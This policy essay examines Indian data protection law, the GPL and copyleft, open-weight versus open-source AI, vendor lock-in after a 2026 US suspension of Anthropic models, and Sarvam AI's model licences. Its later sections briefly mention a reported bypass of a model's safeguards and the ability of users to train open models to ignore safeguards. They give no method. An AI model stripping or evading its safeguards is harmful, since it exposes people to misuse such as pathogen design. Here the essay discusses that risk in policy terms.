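The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 differs greatly from the law Choudhary and Moglen wanted. Sridhar (2024) points out in *The Elephant Not in the Room* that it relies on consent and does little about behavioural tracking. It also exempts government activity for national security and public order, criminal investigation, and statistical research, rather than covering the state without exception. Mathew (2026) argues in *When the State Forgets to Forget* that these exemptions do not meet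 the Supreme Court's standard of proportionality, under which the state may limit privacy no more than its purpose requires.

The act also creates a Data Protection Board, which ISAS (2023), a research institute in Singapore, called "a creature of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology". In comments to the telecom regulator, SFLC.in (2017) had itself called for an independent data protection authority "under the aegis of" the same ministry. That sounds similar, but SFLC.in presumably expected the law to guarantee the authority's independence.

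The Indian ministry in charge of AI policy also secretly orders websites and accounts blocked, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants stricter rules on technology companies. Binding duties need a regulator that can demand information and punish companies, but a company that depends on the ministry's goodwill over its AI products has another reason not to resist a takedown order. New powers over AI and over online content can easily arrive together, as they did in February 2026, when the labelling rules also shortened the deadline for takedowns.

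Parliament could reduce the risk by giving AI and data protection to a body outside the ministry, making its decisions public and denying it any power to remove speech. The access logs and deposits that Choudhary and Moglen proposed would suit this body because neither requires it to judge speech. But in 2018 they asked only for "a public regulator" and did not explain who should appoint it or how it could stay independent of the government.

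## Free software and open-source AI

Choudhary has spent much of her career working to give users the legal right to run, inspect and change software themselves. Like laws that regulate technology companies, this right limits what those companies can do to their users.

### The GNU General Public License

Choudhary, in *The What, Why and How of the GPL*, an undated article written mainly for businesses, explains the best-known legal tool for this. The GNU General Public License (GPL) covers the Linux kernel and many other programs. Copyright normally stops people from copying or changing a program without its owner's permission. The GPL gives everyone that permission, in the form of four freedoms:

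- to run the program for any purpose
- to study its source code and use what they learn
- to modify or reuse any part of it
- to share it, changed or unchanged, with anyone or no one.

Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 require little beyond attribution and a copy of the licence text, as the Indian law firm Khurana & Khurana explains, so a company can improve the program and sell the result as a closed product. Under the GPL's "copyleft" condition, anyone who distributes a work based on the program must license it on the same terms. Choudhary also describes this as a "hereditary effect" and presents it as a hack of copyright law, because it protects users with a right that normally strengthens owners.

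For example, a phone maker that adapts the Linux kernel can charge what it likes for its phones, but it must offer buyers the source code of its version. A buyer can then hire a programmer to look for faults that the maker never fixed.

Under the ordinary GPL, a company that runs a modified program on its own servers and lets people use it over the internet doesn't have to publish its changes, because it hasn't given anyone a copy. A separate licence, the Affero GPL, requires the company to offer those users the modified source code. Most people also use AI through a company's servers.

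Much of Choudhary's article is practical advice. She had represented programmers in disputes with companies that broke their licences, and thought that businesses spent heavily on unlikely risks while neglecting the ones that led to lawsuits. She recommended that companies track the software they take in and distribute, and not rely on expensive code-scanning tools. She called open source "a necessary raw material" for building a company.

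She has also connected free software with India's position in the world. In 2017 she told Open that software made in India "can change the future of the world". Two years earlier, she and Moglen argued in The Hindu that India needed a national innovation policy instead of one on intellectual property rights, according to SFLC.in's *Instituting the Freedom to Share* (2015). Both statements probably reflect the idea that Indian programmers can build on existing work more easily when they don't have to buy permission or ask for it.

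### Weights, code and training data

These freedoms depend on source code, which one programmer writes and another can read. But an AI model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters. Its developers write code that processes an enormous amount of text and gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts the text well. Nobody can read the weights as they would read source code.

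A developer can therefore release the weights, the code or the training data, or any combination of them. Many release only the weights. Mittal (2026), in *Outlooks on Open-Source Innovation at the India AI Impact Summit 2026*, notes that companies have marketed such open-weight models as "open-source" while keeping their data, code and methods closed. This is how the four freedoms apply to them:

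| Freedom | Free software | Model released only as weights |
|---|---|---|
| Run | On any suitable computer | On any computer with enough memory, if the licence permits |
| Study | Read the source code | Test its answers and examine its numbers, but not see its training data |
| Modify | Rewrite any part | Train it further on new examples, but not rebuild it from corrected data |
| Share | Pass on original or changed copies | The same, if the licence permits |

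Suppose a hospital finds that an open-weight model gives bad medical advice in Santali, an Indian language with relatively little text online. The hospital can train the model further on good Santali medical texts, but it can't find out whether the developer's training data included a badly translated manual or someone's medical records.

People disagree about how much a developer must publish for an AI system to be called "open". According to OpenUK's *AI Openness Report* (2026), the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which promotes open technology for development, counts an AI system as a digital public good only if the developer releases the training data under an open licence. The Alliance also accepts that some data should stay private. A useful and carefully made model trained on hospital records could therefore fail to qualify.

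The definition has legal consequences too, because the EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from its duties. The word "open" has also acquired political meanings. Speakers at a summit session on 20 February 2026 treated it as a proxy for democratisation, participation and sovereignty, according to Digital Watch's *Global Perspectives on Openness and Trust in AI* (2026).

Copyleft is also harder to apply to AI because it relies on copyright. It is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, since an automated process produces them.

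### SFLC.in's case and Choudhary's panel

SFLC.in argues for open AI systems that everyone can use and learn from "regardless of social status or financial ability", and believes that open-source models uphold "universal access to knowledge and innovation". An open licence removes one financial barrier, the fee, but users still need computers and people who know how to run the model. It may do more to reduce social barriers, because speakers of a small language can adapt an open model themselves without waiting for a company to find their language profitable.

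That is SFLC.in's position as an organisation. Choudhary herself spoke on 18 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, on a panel about resilience and dependency in AI used by businesses and the public sector. OpenUK, a non-profit organisation for Britain's open-technology sector, hosted the panel. The other speakers were Jimmy Wales, the founder of Wikipedia; Laura Gilbert of the Tony Blair Institute; and Anastasia Stasenko, co-founder of the AI company Pleias. SFLC.in's announcement of the panel, *Building Resilience and breaking dependency in enterprise and public sector AI*, described open source, in SFLC.in's words rather than Choudhary's, as "a structural strategy for accountability and independence".

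According to OpenUK, Choudhary said that sovereignty requires collaboration and cultural representation, that it "does not mean solitude", and that cross-border collaboration has produced robust systems. OpenUK paraphrases her, so the phrase about solitude may not be her exact words. In *On the ground at India's AI Impact Summit*, an article for Computing, Brock adds that Wales "vehemently agreed" with her on the need for openness and collaboration.

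The other speakers differed mainly in emphasis. Stasenko wanted decentralised models tailored to their users, and Gilbert thought that open collaboration could reduce global inequality. Wales said that openness has a financial cost for Wikipedia, because AI companies' bots read so much of its free content. Neither account mentions anyone arguing against open source. But Amanda Brock runs OpenUK, moderated the panel and wrote the Computing article, so both accounts come from a committed supporter.

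### Losing access to a model

OpenUK's *AI Impact Summit 2026, Delhi* lists the panel's subject as how open-source AI can reduce vendor lock-in. The accounts don't show Choudhary making that argument in full.

An agriculture ministry might build a service that answers farmers' questions in Odia using a foreign company's model, which runs on the company's servers. Over a year, the ministry's staff would write software around the model and test it on thousands of local questions. The ministry would then be reluctant to switch to another model because it would have to repeat much of that work.

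The company can then raise its price, change how it handles farmers' data, or retire the model. The company's home government can order it to cut off foreign users. The ministry can't keep using the version it tested because it never had a copy.

The ministry could run an open-weight model on its own servers, pay any competent company to host it, and train it further on Odia farming questions. If the licence were Apache 2.0, the developer couldn't later withdraw permission from a user who followed the terms, although it could release the next version under a stricter licence. But the ministry would take on work that the vendor used to do, such as fixing security problems and keeping the service running.

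India has already distinguished between a model and the company that hosts it. Mittal reports that when the government restricted access to the Chinese company DeepSeek's online services, it was mainly worried about data being stored on Chinese servers, not about the open model itself. The head of Mistral, a French AI company that would benefit if India favored open source, told Bloomberg during the summit that open source was a "safer bet" for the country, according to PYMNTS's *Mistral CEO Bets on Open-Source and Local AI*.

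Four months after the panel, customers of the American AI company Anthropic did lose access overnight. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but disagreed that this justified a recall.

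The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the commerce secretary reserved the right to reimpose them.

Choudhary is not known to have commented on the episode or compared it with the panel's argument. Ben Lipczynski, a director at the software-support company Origina, drew a similar lesson for businesses in *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk*, arguing that a contract alone can't guarantee access and that companies should plan for losing it.

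The episode supports the central claim, since customers who had done nothing wrong lost a service because of a decision they couldn't influence. Indian organisations are exposed to this risk too. Tata Consultancy Services, one of India's largest technology companies, has agreed to build products on Anthropic's models for clients that include the public sector. But the disruption lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's other models remained available. A ministry whose software wasn't tied to one model could have switched to another. An open model would have kept running, but the ministry might have had to accept worse answers all year to avoid a few weeks' disruption. A ministry could also rent the better model and keep an open one as a backup.

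### The dispute over Sarvam's models

One Indian candidate for that role comes from Sarvam AI, a company in Bengaluru. OpenUK puts its government funding at 220 crore rupees, about $24 million. On the day of Choudhary's panel, Sarvam launched two language models, Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B, with roughly 30 and 105 billion parameters. The company said it would release both as open source (Padmanabhan, 2026, *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models*).

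OpenUK objected that the licence prohibited commercial use without Sarvam's written permission. Open-source licences must allow use for any purpose, so OpenUK considered this "open washing", or calling something open source when it isn't. In its press release, *OpenUK Report on AI Openness at the Delhi Impact Summit 2026* (Lwin, 2026), OpenUK made a similar complaint about launches at the summit but did not name Sarvam.

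OpenUK's report calls the restricted models "Kaze and Edge", so OpenUK may have confused the two large models with other Sarvam products. But the report also mentions that Sarvam planned to release open weights soon afterwards.

Sarvam released both models under Apache 2.0 on 6 March, according to Open Source For You (2026). This settled the complaint about commercial use, but not the one about the word "open". Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* offers the weights for download and points to sample code for running them. It describes the training data, which the company curated itself, but doesn't offer it for download. By the Digital Public Goods Alliance's standard, these are open-weight models, not open-source AI.

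The first versions weren't especially strong. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gave the larger model 18 points on its general index, compared with 33 for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model of similar size. Both Sarvam models also tended to answer questions they should have declined for lack of knowledge.

On 22 November Sarvam released an upgrade to the larger model. The model's average score on eight tests of conversational agents rose from 42.6 to 73.9, and its score on Indian languages from 30.1 to 79.1, according to a Taiwanese report by 葉 (2026), *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行*.

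Critics have also faulted Sarvam for selling access to other developers' models, including foreign ones, which some saw as a departure from its original purpose. Its co-founder Pratyush Kumar replied that this doesn't conflict with training its own models. Hosting foreign open models in India seems compatible with Choudhary's view that sovereignty doesn't require isolation.

Apache 2.0 lacks copyleft, the protection that Choudhary's GPL article values most. The Free Press Journal's *Sarvam AI Unveils Prism Decision-Making Model With 44ms Response Time* reported that in November Sarvam launched Prism, a decision-making model built on Sarvam 105B that businesses can adapt and run themselves. Another company could also build on Sarvam 105B and keep its improvements secret, even though the government provided the computing power to train the original. A copyleft licence would aim to prevent this,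 though courts might not enforce one on model weights. But Khurana & Khurana note that copyleft can make software harder to combine with other systems, which might put some public bodies off. Choudhary is not known to have commented on Sarvam's licence.

### Chips and computing power

A ministry that runs its own model still needs chips. CIOL reported that Sarvam trained its models in India, but on processors supplied through a government programme and with technical support from the American chipmaker Nvidia. The United States can restrict chip exports as well as access to models, and an open licence does not prevent restrictions on chips.

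Supporters of open models can reply that a chip already in an Indian data centre keeps working when export rules change, whereas a model on an American server can stop working the same day. Running an open model can also take little hardware. A compressed version of Sarvam's November upgrade runs on a single Nvidia graphics card with 96 GB of memory, 葉 reported. That would be enough to keep a service going, but not to train the next large model.

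India probably can't remove the dependence entirely. Mittal argues that most governments can't afford to build everything from chip factories to advanced models. Takshashila Institution's *Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get* (2026) similarly expresses doubt that India can build every layer itself, and recommends concentrating on open source, practical uses and wide adoption. Choudhary's remarks at the panel are consistent with this, since she spoke of collaboration rather than self-sufficiency.

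### Models that nobody can recall

Misuse is a more serious problem for the case for openness. Anthropic could disable Fable 5 for everyone because the model ran on servers it controlled. A developer that releases a model's weights can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. That protects the ministry from losing its model, but it also means the developer can't take the model away from criminals it later finds using it.

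Users can also train an open model to ignore its safeguards. At the summit, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned that capable open-source biology models "could help people create new pathogens". OpenUK answered that open source threatens OpenAI's profits, which may be true but doesn't make the warning wrong.

A better reply is that openness lets outside researchers look for dangerous faults, and that the risk depends on what a model can do. A model that answers farmers' questions in Odia poses much less danger than one that can design a virus, so a government could encourage the first and restrict the second. The declaration that 88 countries and international organisations adopted after the summit allows for this, because it supports open-source AI applications only "where appropriate".

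The safety obligation that Choudhary proposed in 2024 would matter more for open models than for closed ones, since the developer of an open model has to find the worst faults before releasing the weights. She hasn't said whether the obligation should stop a developer from releasing a model that fails its tests. The cost of the tests could be a barrier for a small free-software project.
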